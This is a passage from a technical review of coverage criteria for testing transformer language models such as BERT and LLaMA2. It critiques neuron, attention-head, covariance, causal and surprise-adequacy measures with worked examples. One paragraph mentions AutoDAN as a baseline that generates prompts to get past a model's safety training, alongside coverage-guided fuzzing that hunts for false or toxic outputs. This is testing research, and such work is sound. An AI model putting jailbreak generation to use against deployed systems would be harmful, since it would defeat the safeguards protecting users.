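Coverage-guided and random selection each added 6,541 texts for SST-2 and 14,005 for QQP, so this experiment has the same-size random control that the filtering experiment lacked. The paper concludes that coverage-guided selection can improve accuracy on both datasets. However, both methods improved accuracy over the original data, and random selection was slightly better than coverage-guided selection on SST-2 and slightly worse on QQP.

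The 0.07-point advantage on QQP is too small to be convincing. On a test set of 40,000 pairs, the size Ren and colleagues list for QQP, it amounts to 28 pairs. The standard error of one accuracy figure at that size is about 0.14 points. Retraining with a different random seed could also change accuracy by more than 0.07 points, and the paper doesn't report the variation between runs.

### Little sign of replication

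Few researchers seem to have followed up on MNCOVER. In their 2025 survey, Guo and colleagues list it as the only coverage criterion designed for transformers. They describe how it works but report no independent test of it. Ren and colleagues believe their 2026 study is the first to evaluate traditional neuron coverage criteria on transformer language models. They neither test nor cite MNCOVER, although COVER is a direct adaptation of KMNC, one of the criteria they evaluate.

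The code has attracted little activity either. QData created the repository on 3 May 2022 and last updated it eight days later, and by January 2025 it had no forks. The repository links to the trained masks and initialization files, which a replication could reuse. The most useful replication would fix the threshold in advance, compare MNCOVER with random subsets of the same size, and count how many distinct weaknesses each suite still reveals.

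## Coverage of attention heads and attention patterns

BERT-base has 144 attention heads whatever the length of the text, so a criterion that counts heads needs far fewer records than one that bins single attention weights. To be useful, the criterion has to distinguish the different things that one head can do, because every head produces an output on every text. If a head counted as covered once it had run, one sentence would give 100% coverage, much as almost any input executes every line of a network's code.

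*LeCov* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2024) does this with statistics of each head's output vector. It defines nine criteria for large language models: four for attention heads, three for neurons and two for the uncertainty of the model's predictions. Xie and colleagues tested the criteria on three text generators, LLaMA2-7B, LLaMA2-13B and Vicuna, but not on any encoder.

### Reducing a head's output to one number

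Let A be the set of heads, and let o_a(x, t) be the output vector of head a at step t, when the model generates the t-th token of its response to prompt x. A statistic κ turns this vector into one number. LeCov divides the interval between a lower and an upper bound of κ into k sections and gives the share of sections that the test suite T reaches:

coverage(T, k) = Σ_a (number of a's sections that contain κ(o_a(x, t)) for some x ∈ T and some t) / (k · |A|)

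The four attention criteria apply KMNC to attention heads instead of neurons. They differ only in κ, which is the mean (KMAC), variance (KVAC), kurtosis (KKAC) or skewness (KSAC) of the numbers in the vector. Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is.

In the following invented example, one head outputs four numbers. Their mean can range from 0 to 4 and their variance from 0 to 2, and k is 4.

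| Head output | Mean | Section of the mean | Variance | Section of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0, 0) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 2 |
| (0, 0, 0, 2) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 2 |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| (3, 3, 2, 2) | 2.5 | 3 | 0.25 | 1 |

KMAC and KVAC are both 2/4, or 50%. KMAC cannot distinguish the first three outputs from one another, and KVAC cannot distinguish the last two. None of the four criteria can distinguish the first two outputs, because they contain the same numbers in a different order. Yet the projection W_O, which mixes the head outputs, would normally turn those two vectors into quite different additions to the residual stream. Rotating the head's axes can also change all four statistics without changing any prediction.

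The main text of *LeCov* gives no value for k and doesn't explain how to set the bounds. It also gives the output size of one LLaMA-7B head as 4,096, which is the combined size for all 32 heads in a layer. Each head produces 128 numbers. If the code computes its statistics over all 4,096, the criteria have 32 units, one per layer, instead of 1,024. The code is worth checking before reusing the criteria.

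### Neuron criteria that follow the output over time

The three neuron criteria take account of the many steps in which a generator writes its response:

- Instant hyperactive neuron coverage (IHNC) is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold h at one or more steps.
- Instant top-k neuron coverage (ITNC) is the share that rank among the k most active in their layer at one or more steps.
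- Frequent hyperactive neuron coverage (FHNC) is the share that exceed h at more than r steps of a single response.

Suppose a neuron outputs 0.2, 1.5, 0.9 and 1.1 over four steps. With h = 1 and r = 2, the neuron counts toward IHNC but not FHNC, because its output exceeds h only twice.

An encoder has no generation steps, but token positions can take their place. IHNC then becomes ordinary NC with the maximum taken over positions. FHNC adds a distinction between units that respond to one word and units that respond throughout the text. Like the maximum rule, FHNC would favour long texts.

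The attention criteria carry over in the same way. With k = 100, BERT-base would have 14,400 sections for each statistic. Text length affects these statistics too. If a head spreads its attention evenly over P tokens with independent value vectors, the variance of its output is proportional to 1/P, so the variance for a 40-token text is a quarter of that for a 10-token text. KVAC could therefore rise simply because a suite contains texts of many lengths.

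### Coverage rises with more kinds of question

To see whether the criteria respond to variety, Xie and colleagues started from 100 questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite false answers. The starting questions came from one, two, three or all of the benchmark's categories. Random changes to them produced 1,000 test cases each time. For LLaMA2-7B, coverage rose as follows:

| Categories | KMAC | KSAC | ITNC | IHNC |
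|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.080 | 0.092 | 0.188 | 0.908 |
| Two | 0.082 | 0.096 | 0.202 | 0.924 |
| Three | 0.084 | 0.099 | 0.217 | 0.956 |
| All | 0.094 | 0.191 | 0.321 | 0.996 |

All nine criteria changed in the expected direction on this model. There were small exceptions on other models, such as KVAC falling from 0.075 to 0.071 on LLaMA2-13B when the second category was added. This can happen because each suite was generated from scratch.

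A single category already covers 91% of neurons, so IHNC has little room to rise. KMAC stays below 10% even with all categories, either because the tests leave most of the heads' behaviour unexplored or because the bounds are much wider than the values heads normally produce. The paper omits the details about k and the bounds needed to tell which. The experiment also has no repeated runs, so differences as small as 0.002 between one and two categories could be due to chance.

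### Ranking tests by coverage

A tester who can check only some responses would like to start with those most likely to be wrong. Xie and colleagues ranked test cases by the coverage each achieved and selected the top 5%, 10% or 15%. They compared this with random selection and with DeepGini, MaxP and Margin, which select tests where the model's output probabilities favor one answer less strongly.

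They report mean absolute error (lower is better) but don't say which two quantities it compares. On RealToxicityPrompt, a dataset of prompts that may lead to toxic text, the absolute and squared errors are equal. This happens when every error is either 0 or 1, so the figure is probably the share of selected prompts that did not produce a toxic response.

No criterion was reliably better than random choice. For Vicuna, the approximate errors were:

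| Method | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | RealToxicityPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| Best of DeepGini, MaxP and Margin | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.95 |
| KKAC (attention) | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| FHNC (neurons) | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| KMEC (entropy of the next token) | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

FHNC did well on both question sets but did worse than random selection on toxicity. If, as it seems, an error means a toxic output, about 4% of the prompts FHNC selected produced toxic text, compared with 16% for random selection and 19% for KKAC. KKAC, the attention criterion, had the advantage only on toxicity.

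Results for LLaMA2-7B were just as uneven. KSAC had the lowest error on Natural Questions, about 0.52 against 0.63 for random choice, and ITNC averaged 0.49 on TriviaQA. KMLC, which covers ranges of the model's output likelihood, was the best criterion on TruthfulQA at 0.41, but its error on the other two question sets was about 0.71, worse than random choice.

The paper concludes that its criteria typically outperform the baselines and advises testers to start with the attention and neuron criteria. That advice is too optimistic, because although one of nine criteria will often beat the baselines on a given dataset, the tester would have to know in advance which one. Some of the gains may also come from response length. A longer response has more steps and therefore more chances to reach new sections, so ranking by coverage partly ranks by length. The paper doesn't check whether ranking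 by length alone would do as well.

### Guided testing and its best criterion

Coverage can also guide the search for new tests. LeCov takes a prompt from a queue and changes it by replacing, deleting, inserting or swapping words or adding punctuation. If the model's response is false or toxic, LeCov records a defect. Otherwise, it returns the changed prompt to the queue only if coverage has increased.

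On LLaMA2-7B, the average success rate (the share of test cases that trigger a defect) was 76% with coverage guidance and 57% with the baselines. On Vicuna, the rates were 49% and 43%. The baseline averages combine random queueing with two versions of AutoDAN, a method for generating prompts that get past a model's safety training. Random queueing is the fairest control because it keeps the rest of the program the same. On Natural Questions with LLaMA2-7B, random queueing reached 60%, the better version of AutoDAN reached 70%, and guidance by IHNC reached 86%.

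IHNC, which uses a simple neuron threshold and not attention heads, was the most successful criterion in six of the eight combinations of model and dataset. Its lead is hard to explain because its coverage may have been nearly saturated. In the experiment with question categories, the suites drawn from all categories already gave an IHNC of about 97% on LLaMA2-13B and Vicuna and 99.6% on LLaMA2-7B. If coverage was as high here, few changed prompts could have increased it, so the criterion could have given little guidance.

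Some of the recorded defects may also come from damaged questions. Deleting a word from "Who directed the film?" can leave a question with no correct answer, and a judge may then mark any reply as untruthful. Ren and colleagues avoided random word swaps in their own experiments because a swap can change a sentence's meaning. Damaged questions affect the random control too, so they don't explain the gap between the methods, but they make the absolute success rates less informative.

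### Recurring patterns in BERT

LeCov looks at what a head outputs. A tester could instead look at where the head directs its attention, since many of BERT's heads behave in recognisable ways. In *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues found heads that attend mainly to the separator token, heads that attend to the previous or next token and heads that spread their attention broadly. Others follow grammar, for example by linking a verb's object to its verb. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019), an earlier paper by the first author of *BERT Busters*, sorted attention maps into five types:

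| Pattern | Where the weight goes |
|---|---|
| Vertical | To the start marker or separator from nearly every position |
| Diagonal | To the same token or its neighbours |
| Vertical and diagonal | To both |
| Block | To tokens in the same sentence, when the input has two |
| Heterogeneous | To tokens that vary with the input, in no fixed shape |

A criterion could count each combination of head and pattern as a unit, which would give 144 × 5 = 720 units in BERT-base, but some of these would be unreachable. The block pattern needs two sentences, so on single film reviews the score could never exceed 80%. A head that always attends to the next token would leave four of its five units uncovered, however good the tests were.

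Covering the reachable units would reveal little about faults. A head that always attends to the next token has the same diagonal pattern on "not bad" and "not good", whether or not the model interprets either phrase correctly. A head that links verbs to their objects would probably fall under "heterogeneous", which contains the most interesting behaviour but would be the easiest type to cover, since one text would be enough.

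There is better evidence that different heads output different information. In *Roles and Utilization of Attention Heads in Transformer-based Neural Language Models*, Jo and Myaeng (2020) trained a simple classifier on the 64 numbers that each BERT-base head outputs at the start marker, for ten tasks such as predicting a sentence's length or whether its subject is plural. Sentence length was easiest to read from heads in the lower layers, subject number from the middle layers and word order from the upper ones.

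They then joined the outputs of the 12 best heads for each task, which gives 768 numbers, the same as a full layer output. Classifiers using these heads predicted length with 95.0% accuracy, compared with 58.0% for the last layer and 87.8% for the best single layer. For subject number, the heads reached 88.2%, the last layer 82.0% and the best single layer 84.7%. This is a good reason to count heads separately. It also suggests that LeCov discards a lot of information, because the classifiers used all 64 numbers from each head and LeCov keeps one. But a classifier can show only that the information is present, not that BERT uses it in its own predictions.

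### Heads that a model can lose

Many heads seem to be unnecessary. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed about 40% of BERT's heads with no noticeable loss of accuracy. That would be about 58 of the 144 heads in BERT-base. A test suite that never exercised those 58 would have 60% head coverage, but adding tests that exercise them might reveal nothing about the model's ordinary predictions.

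However, it would be risky to drop heads that seem removable from the coverage count. Accuracy on a standard test set is a poor measure of performance on rare inputs, so a head that matters only for double negatives or misspelled names would look removable. Testers hope coverage will reveal such inputs.

Redundancy between heads also complicates coverage. *How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?* (2023), a study of image encoders, compared each head's effect on its own layer with its effect on the whole model. Some heads were important by the first measure but not the second, because heads in later layers did similar work. If two heads in BERT can stand in for each other, removing either one does little harm, but removing both may do a lot. Counting them separately then overstates the model's variety, while leaving both out would miss a function the model depends on.

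A tester could look for such overlap in the weights. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, treat the weights of each head as a 64-dimensional subspace of the residual stream. With θ₁ to θ₆₄ as the angles between two such subspaces, the overlap is:

PK = cos² θ₁ + … + cos² θ₆₄

PK is 64 when the two subspaces are identical and 0 when they are perpendicular. It depends only on the subspaces, so rotating a head's internal axes doesn't change it. Two random 64-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space have an expected PK of 64² / 768 ≈ 5.3, so values well above this indicate a real relationship. In GPT-2 small, connections between heads that earlier research had found to work together stood out more clearly with PK than with an older measure.

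Yamagiwa and colleagues mainly compare what an earlier head writes with what a later head reads. For coverage, it would be more useful to group heads that overlap both in what they read and in what they write. These groups would still be a hypothesis about behaviour, because heads with similar weights can act differently on the inputs that matter. Nobody seems to have tried this grouping on BERT.

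Assigning a role to each head and counting roles would be harder still. Researchers commonly accept that a head has a role when removing it damages some behaviour, its output encodes the relevant information, and restoring that output repairs the damage. Quirke (2026) argues in *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* that a head can meet all three conditions and still fail a stricter test of whether its role transfers.

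### Different attention weights, same output

Even when coverage is based on precise attention weights, it can count differences that have no effect. Suppose one head computes its output for "bad" in "The film was not bad at all." from three other words, including "at" and "all", which happen to have the same value vector. Shifting weight from "at" to "all" changes the attention pattern but not the head's output for "bad".

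| Word | Value vector | Weight in pattern 1 | Weight in pattern 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | (2, 0) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| at | (1, 1) | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| all | (1, 1) | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Head output | | (1.2, 0.8) | (1.2, 0.8) |

Later layers receive the same vector from this head in both cases. A criterion that bins single weights, such as the one Sekhon and colleagues proposed, would count the second pattern as new coverage, but LeCov would not, because it measures the head's output.

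Different attention patterns can produce the same output even when the value vectors differ. If three words have the value vectors (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1), a head outputs (1, 1) whether it divides its attention equally between the first two words or attends only to the third.

In long texts, every row of attention weights has alternatives like these. Let a be a row of P weights and V the matrix of P value vectors. A change δ leaves the output and the sum of the weights unaltered if:

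δV = 0 and Σ_j δ_j = 0

These are 64 + 1 = 65 equations in P unknowns, so they always have a nonzero solution when a text has at least 66 tokens. Softmax weights are all positive, so a small enough change keeps them positive. At 128 tokens, the weights can vary in at least 63 independent directions without affecting the head's output. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2020) made essentially this argument in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, that the output doesn't determine the weights when a text is longer than the head's dimension.

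This argument is weaker for short texts. In most of the datasets that testers have used with encoders, a typical text has fewer than 66 tokens, and at that length different weights can give the same output only if the value vectors happen to be related. The argument also does not show that BERT would ever produce both patterns on the same text, because a trained head computes one set of weights for each input. It does show that a new attention pattern is not, by itself, evidence of new behaviour.

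A head can apply the same attention weights to two sentences and move different information, because the value vectors differ. Queries and keys determine where a head takes information from, while values and the output projection determine what it passes on. Pattern coverage would measure only where the information comes from.

### Proposals to count patterns, queries, keys and values

No published criterion appears to count types of attention pattern, or to use queries, keys and values as coverage units. LeCov comes closest to counting pattern types, but it summarises outputs. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) also uses attention, but its coverage units are requirements in the prompt rather than parts of the model. It increases a language model's attention to one requirement, and a test covers that requirement if the test then becomes more probable.

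Coverage criteria for other networks could be adapted to attention. TensorFuzz, as described in the survey by Guo and colleagues, starts a new cluster whenever a layer's output is far enough from all earlier ones, and counts the clusters. The same method could count kinds of attention maps without a predefined list, although maps of different sizes would first need a common format. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) work on finding patterns automatically, which could also replace a hand-made list.

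Ren and colleagues recommend that future criteria use queries, keys and values, because these might help separate inputs that cause errors from harmless noise. They offer no experimental evidence for this, and there are some mathematical reasons for caution besides the lack of fixed axes within a head.

Keys are an especially poor choice. Let q_i be the query at position i and k_j the key at position j. Adding the same bias vector b to every key changes the score to:

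q_i · (k_j + b) = q_i · k_j + q_i · b

Adding the same vector b to every key adds q_i · b to every score in row i. This doesn't change the attention weights, because softmax gives the same output when a constant is added to a whole row. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the same weights as scores of 5, 4 and 3. Changing BERT's key biases can therefore move every key across a fixed threshold without changing any prediction, and the same is true of raw attention scores. Measuring coverage relative to the ranges seen in training would correct for the shift in the keys, which is constant, but not for the shift in the scores, which varies with the query.

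Lengths of queries and keys aren't fixed either, because doubling all queries and halving all keys leaves their products unchanged.

A more promising unit would combine the attention weight with what it moves. For head h, the contribution of position j to position i is:

c_ij = ‖a_ij · v_j W_O,h‖

Here a_ij is the attention weight, v_j is the value vector without its bias and W_O,h is the head's part of the output projection. Rotating the head's internal axes or the residual stream doesn't change this length. A head that puts nearly all its weight on a separator with a near-zero value vector would register as nearly inactive, which is closer to its real effect. Using contributions would still leave some false differences. In the example with equal value vectors, moving weight from "at" to "all" would change two contributions but not the head's output.

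## Coverage of whole-layer outputs

Criteria that score one unit at a time miss cases where two units each stay within their usual range but take a combination of values that no training text has produced. Three other criteria use a layer's whole output vector. Neural coverage (NLC) measures how widely the vectors spread, causality-aware coverage (CC) counts detectable links between units in different layers, and surprise adequacy measures how far a new vector lies from those of the training data. Researchers developed all three mainly on image classifiers.

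### Neural coverage as a measure of spread

*Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* builds NLC from the covariance of each pair of neurons in a layer, which is the average product of their deviations from their means. A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance. With m_l neurons in layer l, the score is:

NLC = Σ_l (1/m_l²) · Σ_i Σ_j |cov(i, j)|

The formula needs no threshold or choice of k, but its score has no maximum. The paper advises developers to raise the score as high as they can. Kim and colleagues object that this gives developers no point at which to stop testing.

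The sum is also larger when neurons are positively correlated. If two neurons have variance 1 and no correlation, the layer scores 2/4 = 0.5. If they always have the same value, it scores 4/4 = 1, although the second neuron adds no information. In a layer of 768 neurons with variance 1, the score is 0.0013 when they vary independently and 1 when they all have the same value.

Ren and colleagues record four outputs per layer in BERT-base. The covariance matrices for these outputs hold about 134 million numbers, or 538 megabytes at four bytes each. This is manageable, but about 20 times what KMNC stores with k = 100.

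### Why an extra test can lower the score

Suppose that n tests have given a neuron a mean of μ and a variance of σ², and that a new test gives it the value x. The new variance is:

σ²_new = n/(n + 1) · σ² + n/(n + 1)² · (x − μ)²

This is less than σ² when (x − μ)² is less than σ² · (n + 1)/n, so the variance falls if:

|x − μ| < σ · √((n + 1)/n)

Ren and colleagues print the fraction upside down, as n/(n + 1) instead of (n + 1)/n. For the points −1 and 1, which have mean 0 and variance 1, the correct fraction gives a limit of √(3/2) ≈ 1.22, while the inverted one gives 0.82. Adding a point at 1.1 lowers the variance to 0.936, which is consistent only with the first limit. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n in the variance doesn't explain the discrepancy, because the condition stays the same.

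With many earlier tests, the limit is close to one standard deviation. If a neuron's values are normally distributed, about 68% of new values are within it and lower the neuron's variance. NLC sums many variances and covariances, so it may not fall as often, but a fall is ordinary and doesn't mean the new test is bad.

A new input also changes the covariance less when more inputs came before it. The paper's experiments start from the covariance of the training data. After 50,000 training inputs, a test value ten standard deviations from the mean raises a neuron's variance by only 0.2%.

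### The incremental version depends on the order of the tests

The original paper updates the score only when it would increase, so the score never falls. Ren and colleagues call the score without this rule NLC and the score with it NLC+, so their "NLC" differs from the original procedure. They describe NLC+ as adding an input only when it increases the Frobenius norm of the covariance matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). That rule may accept different inputs from a rule based on absolute values.

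Kim and colleagues illustrate the problem with four tests that give a neuron the values 10, −10, 5 and −5. In this order, the first two give a variance of 100 and the rule discards the others. If 5 and −5 come first, the variance is 25, and adding 10 and −10 raises it to 62.5. The score also depends on batch size, because all four tests in a single batch would give 62.5 in any order.

Under this rule, adding tests at the end of the suite cannot lower the score, but adding them at the beginning can. In this example, the suite with only 10 and −10 scores 100, and putting 5 and −5 before them reduces the score to 62.5.

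The effect is large enough to matter on real data. Kim and colleagues shuffled the test images 20 times for each of three image classifiers. The gap between the highest and lowest scores was 0.8% to 4.2% of the highest score on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and 7.5% to 10.4% on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. A tester comparing two suites should therefore repeat the calculation with the inputs in several random orders, or use the full covariance and accept that the score measures spread and can fall as inputs are added.

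### Rotations and outliers affect different norms

Rotating a layer's vectors by an orthogonal matrix Q changes their covariance matrix from Σ to QᵀΣQ. The rotation preserves the matrix's eigenvalues, which are the variances along its principal directions, but it can change the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Suppose one of two coordinates has variance 2 and the other is constant, so the sum is 2. After a 45-degree rotation, all four entries have absolute value 1 and the sum is 4.

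The difference can be much larger with 768 coordinates. If the vectors vary along only one direction, the sum is 768 times as large when that direction weights all coordinates equally as when it lies along a single coordinate. NLC on head outputs or stream coordinates therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of axes. NLC on feed-forward hidden units doesn't have this problem.

Several other summaries of the covariance matrix depend only on its eigenvalues, so rotation doesn't change them. The trace is the sum of the eigenvalues, the determinant is their product, the spectral norm is the largest one, and the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. These summaries respond very differently to outliers. In the following invented example, one of 768 uncorrelated coordinates is an outlier with variance 400, and the rest have variance 1.

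| Summary of the covariance matrix | Does a rotation change it? | Effect of doubling the outlier's variance | Effect of doubling the other 767 variances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute entries (NLC) | Yes | +34% | +66% |
| Trace | No | +34% | +66% |
| Frobenius norm | No | +99.6% | +0.7% |
| Spectral norm | No | +100% | None |
| Determinant | No | Multiplied by 2 | Multiplied by 2⁷⁶⁷ |

The Frobenius norm solves the rotation problem but makes the outlier problem worse, since it hardly changes when all the ordinary variances double. One coordinate can also dominate NLC. If the outlier had a correlation of only 0.03 with each of the other coordinates, its row and column would make up 63% of the sum.

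Kim and colleagues recommend the determinant because it reflects the volume that the vectors fill. They give two examples with three neurons, each with variance 4. In the first, neighbouring neurons have a covariance of 1 and the other pair has none. In the second, only the first and third neurons covary, with a covariance of 2. The absolute entries of the covariance matrix add up to 16 in both examples, but the determinant is 56 in the first and 48 in the second. Another advantage is that rescaling a coordinate multiplies the determinant of every suite by the same factor, so the scale of an outlier coordinate does not affect which of two suites ranks higher.

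On BERT's layer outputs, however, the determinant is zero for every suite. The normalized coordinates always add up to zero before the learned gain and bias, so the vectors have no spread in one direction and one eigenvalue is zero. The same is true of averages over positions. Leaving out any one coordinate fixes this if the suite has at least 768 texts, the minimum for 767 coordinates to have a nonzero determinant. Reporting the logarithm is also better, because raising all 767 remaining variances by 1% would multiply the determinant by about 2,000.

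### Adding up layers with different scales

NLC adds the scores of all layers without adjusting for their scale. Kim and colleagues found that the last layer supplied over 89% of the total in every image classifier and dataset they tested. A score determined mostly by one layer is a poor measure of the whole network, although deeper layers may well represent more meaningful features.

In GPT-2, the residual stream can grow with depth, so later layers could easily dominate. BERT normalizes its layer outputs, which limits this imbalance. The scale of head outputs is arbitrary in both models. Doubling a head's values and halving its part of W_O leaves every prediction unchanged but quadruples the covariances within that head's output.

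Reporting each layer separately, as Kim and colleagues recommend, avoids a total dominated by the layer with the largest numbers. Two suites may then have no clear order, if one scores higher in layer 3 and the other in layer 10, but this is more informative than a ranking based on such a total.

### Causal links between neurons

In *DL_CC*, the code repository for causality-aware coverage, ZhenlanJi argues that earlier criteria do not represent how one neuron influences later ones. In the doctoral thesis *Causality-Driven Interpretation and Inspection of Deep Learning Systems*, Ji adds that conventional methods often rely on correlations, which can be misleading when the data contains spurious relationships.

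Ren and colleagues describe the procedure. It starts with a graph whose set of links E joins neurons in adjacent layers. For each link from an earlier neuron x to a later neuron y, the program does the following:

1. It takes the other neurons v₁ to v_k that could influence both x and y, and gives each a weight α_i = |cov(v_i, x)| / Σ_j |cov(v_j, x)|.
2. It shrinks each of them to v′_i = (1 − α_i) · v_i.
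3. It recalculates the later neuron from x and the shrunken values, which gives y′.
4. It tests whether x and y′ are statistically independent across the test suite. If they are not, the link counts as recovered.

If Ê is the set of recovered links, CC is |E ∩ Ê| / |E|.

Suppose two other neurons have covariances of 0.6 and −0.2 with x. Their weights are 0.75 and 0.25, so the program removes three quarters of the first neuron's value and a quarter of the second's. With only two such neurons, this removes much of the competing influence. But the weights always add up to 1, so if the other 767 coordinates of a BERT layer all count as competing influences, the average weight is 1/767, and the program removes only about 0.13% of an average neuron's value. The recalculated y′ is then almost the same as y, and the test is close to an ordinary correlation test, which CC was meant to improve on.

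The amount of computation is another difficulty. Two fully connected layers of 768 neurons have 589,824 links. Recalculating y′ for one link involves up to 768 earlier neurons, so one text can need about 453 million updates, and 5,000 texts can need 2.3 trillion. Ren and colleagues state how much computation each update takes, but their total counts only one step per link and is therefore too low.

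To limit computation, they select three layers, because earlier work on convolutional image classifiers had found three sufficient. They don't name the layers in their description of the setup, and the image results don't show that three would be enough for a transformer.

CC also measures something narrower than its name suggests. The model's weights determine whether changing x would change y, and the test suite only affects how easily that influence can be detected. In a standard test of linear correlation at the 5% significance level, detecting a correlation of 0.1 with 80% probability takes about 780 texts, and detecting one of 0.03 takes about 8,700. Adding more texts of the same kind could therefore raise CC without exercising anything new. A test at the 5% level would also mark about 5% of unrelated pairs as linked. Ren and colleagues report a CC of only 2.7% for their original samples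 on BERT, so their test must be stricter.

### What a link means beside a skip path

In BERT, the vector H that enters an attention block affects the following feed-forward layer through both the attention output and the skip connection. If a coordinate x of the attention output and a feed-forward hidden unit y both respond to the same word in H, they will be correlated even if x has no effect on y.

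The correction in CC applies to other neurons in the earlier layer and does not remove this common cause unless the graph also includes H. If the program leaves the vector on the skip path unchanged when it recalculates y′, H can create a false link. Holding the vector fixed would isolate the effect of x, but might combine values that never occur together in BERT.

When coverage uses complete layer outputs, a link between coordinate 40 after layer 4 and coordinate 40 after layer 5 may show only that the skip connection carried the old value forward. Layer normalization also makes every output coordinate depend on every input coordinate through the mean and standard deviation, so almost every pair has a real, if tiny, causal link.

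If the three selected layers are far apart, a signal can travel from layer 2 to layer 12 along the skip path, bypassing the computations of layer 6. A graph that links only layer 2 to layer 6 and layer 6 to layer 12 would attribute that influence to layer 6.

Averaging over positions also complicates step 3, because the program cannot recalculate an average hidden value from average inputs alone. If a hidden unit receives 2 at one position and −2 at another, its average output after GELU is about 0.95, but applying GELU to the average input of 0 gives 0. The program would instead have to change x at each position and rerun that part of the model.

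A cleaner causal experiment for an encoder would change one head or hidden unit, leave the skip path intact and measure how the prediction changes. This would require many more runs of the model, but the result would be easier to interpret.

### Surprise adequacy

Jinhan Kim, Robert Feldt and Shin Yoo introduced surprise adequacy in 2019. Kim and Yoo later co-wrote the critique of NLC. Let a(x) be the output of a chosen layer on input x, and let T_c be the training inputs that the model assigns to the same label c as x. The likelihood version is:

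LSA(x) = −log[(1/|T_c|) · Σ_{t ∈ T_c} K(a(x) − a(t))]

K is a Gaussian function, largest when the two outputs are equal. The sum estimates how common outputs like a(x) were in training, so a rare output gets a high score.

The distance version compares two distances:

DSA(x) = ‖a(x) − a(t₁)‖ / ‖a(t₁) − a(t₂)‖

Here t₁ is the nearest training input with the same predicted label as x, and t₂ is the training input nearest to t₁ with a different predicted label. A later version, MDSA, uses the Mahalanobis distance from the mean μ_c of the class, where S_c is the covariance matrix of that class:

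MDSA(x) = √((a(x) − μ_c) S_c⁻¹ (a(x) − μ_c)ᵀ)

These scores have no upper limit. To turn them into surprise coverage, a tester chooses a maximum, divides the range below it into equal buckets and calculates the share of buckets that the test suite reaches.

For example, suppose a layer has two coordinates. The positive training texts lie at (0, 0) and (1, 0), and the negative ones at (4, 0) and (5, 0). The model labels all four of the following tests positive. With a maximum of 2 and four buckets, they score:

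| Layer output | Distance to t₁ | Distance from t₁ to t₂ | DSA | Bucket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 1 | 3 | 0.33 | 1 |
| (3, 0) | 2 | 3 | 0.67 | 2 |
| (1, 3.6) | 3.6 | 3 | 1.20 | 3 |
| (1, −3.6) | 3.6 | 3 | 1.20 | 3 |

The coverage is 75%. The last two tests lie in opposite directions but fall into the same bucket, so surprise coverage does not capture the difference between them, as a measure of spread would.

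DSA can also miss confident errors. If BERT classifies "The film was not bad at all." as negative and gives it a vector in the middle of the negative group, the nearest negative training text will be very close, so the score will be low even though the prediction is wrong.

Rotation does not change DSA, because it preserves distances, but one outlier coordinate can dominate the distance. A difference of 10 in one coordinate adds 100 to the squared distance, while differences of 0.3 in the other 767 add 69 in total. MDSA adjusts for rotation and scale. On BERT's normalized outputs, MDSA's covariance matrix has no inverse for the same reason that the determinant is zero, so the tester again has to drop a coordinate.

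LSA can become infinite when a layer's output has many coordinates. If 768 coordinates vary independently with variance 1, two typical vectors have a squared distance of about 1,536. A Gaussian of width 1 then gives about e⁻⁷⁶⁸, or 10⁻³³⁴, which standard double-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. If every term in the sum rounds to zero, LSA is infinite. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* reports infinite values on adversarial images and attributes them to large neuron outputs. Calculating the sum with logarithms throughout would avoid the infinite values.

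### Tests on text

The same paper compared these measures on a recurrent network that classifies film reviews. One suite contained 17,500 real test reviews. The others contained randomly shuffled versions of just 100 reviews, with either the same number of texts or ten times as many. The table lists the gain over the training data, which for the surprise criteria is the number of buckets reached at the finest setting.

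| Criterion | Real reviews | Shuffled reviews, same number | Shuffled reviews, ten times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLC | 1,280 | 11 | 133 |
| Surprise coverage with LSA | 306 | 214 | 314 |
| Surprise coverage with DSA | 176 | 153 | 185 |
| Surprise coverage with MDSA | 101 | 97 | 229 |

NLC is clearly higher for the real reviews. With MDSA, shuffled copies of 100 reviews reach almost as many buckets as 17,500 real ones, probably because scrambled word order is itself unusual. The paper concludes that surprise coverage responds to dissimilarity from the training data rather than to diversity. Kim and colleagues dispute the assumption that such copies must be less diverse, and show that 100 well-chosen images can preserve most of the variety in a test set's neuron activity. That objection is weaker here because the shuffled texts contain no words from outside the original 100 reviews.

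The size of the NLC gain is harder to accept. A recurrent network's hidden states normally lie between −1 and 1, so each step can add at most 1 to NLC. Over 128 steps, they can add at most 128. If the experiment recorded those states, either most of the 1,280 must come from the network's single output neuron, or the code must scale NLC differently from the formula.

Seah Kim and Shin Yoo applied surprise adequacy to BERT in studies from 2020 and 2021, the first on question answering. Ren and colleagues class surprise adequacy as non-structural because it scores how much an input differs from the training data without dividing the network into units, so they leave it out of their comparison.

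### Choosing a layer in an encoder

When a criterion needs a single layer, testers of image classifiers often choose the deepest one. In BERT, the closest equivalent is the layer-12 vector at the start marker, which the classifier reads. The labels should be easiest to separate there, so the two distances in DSA relate clearly to the decision. But a confidently misclassified text is also most likely to be among the training texts of the wrong class at that layer.

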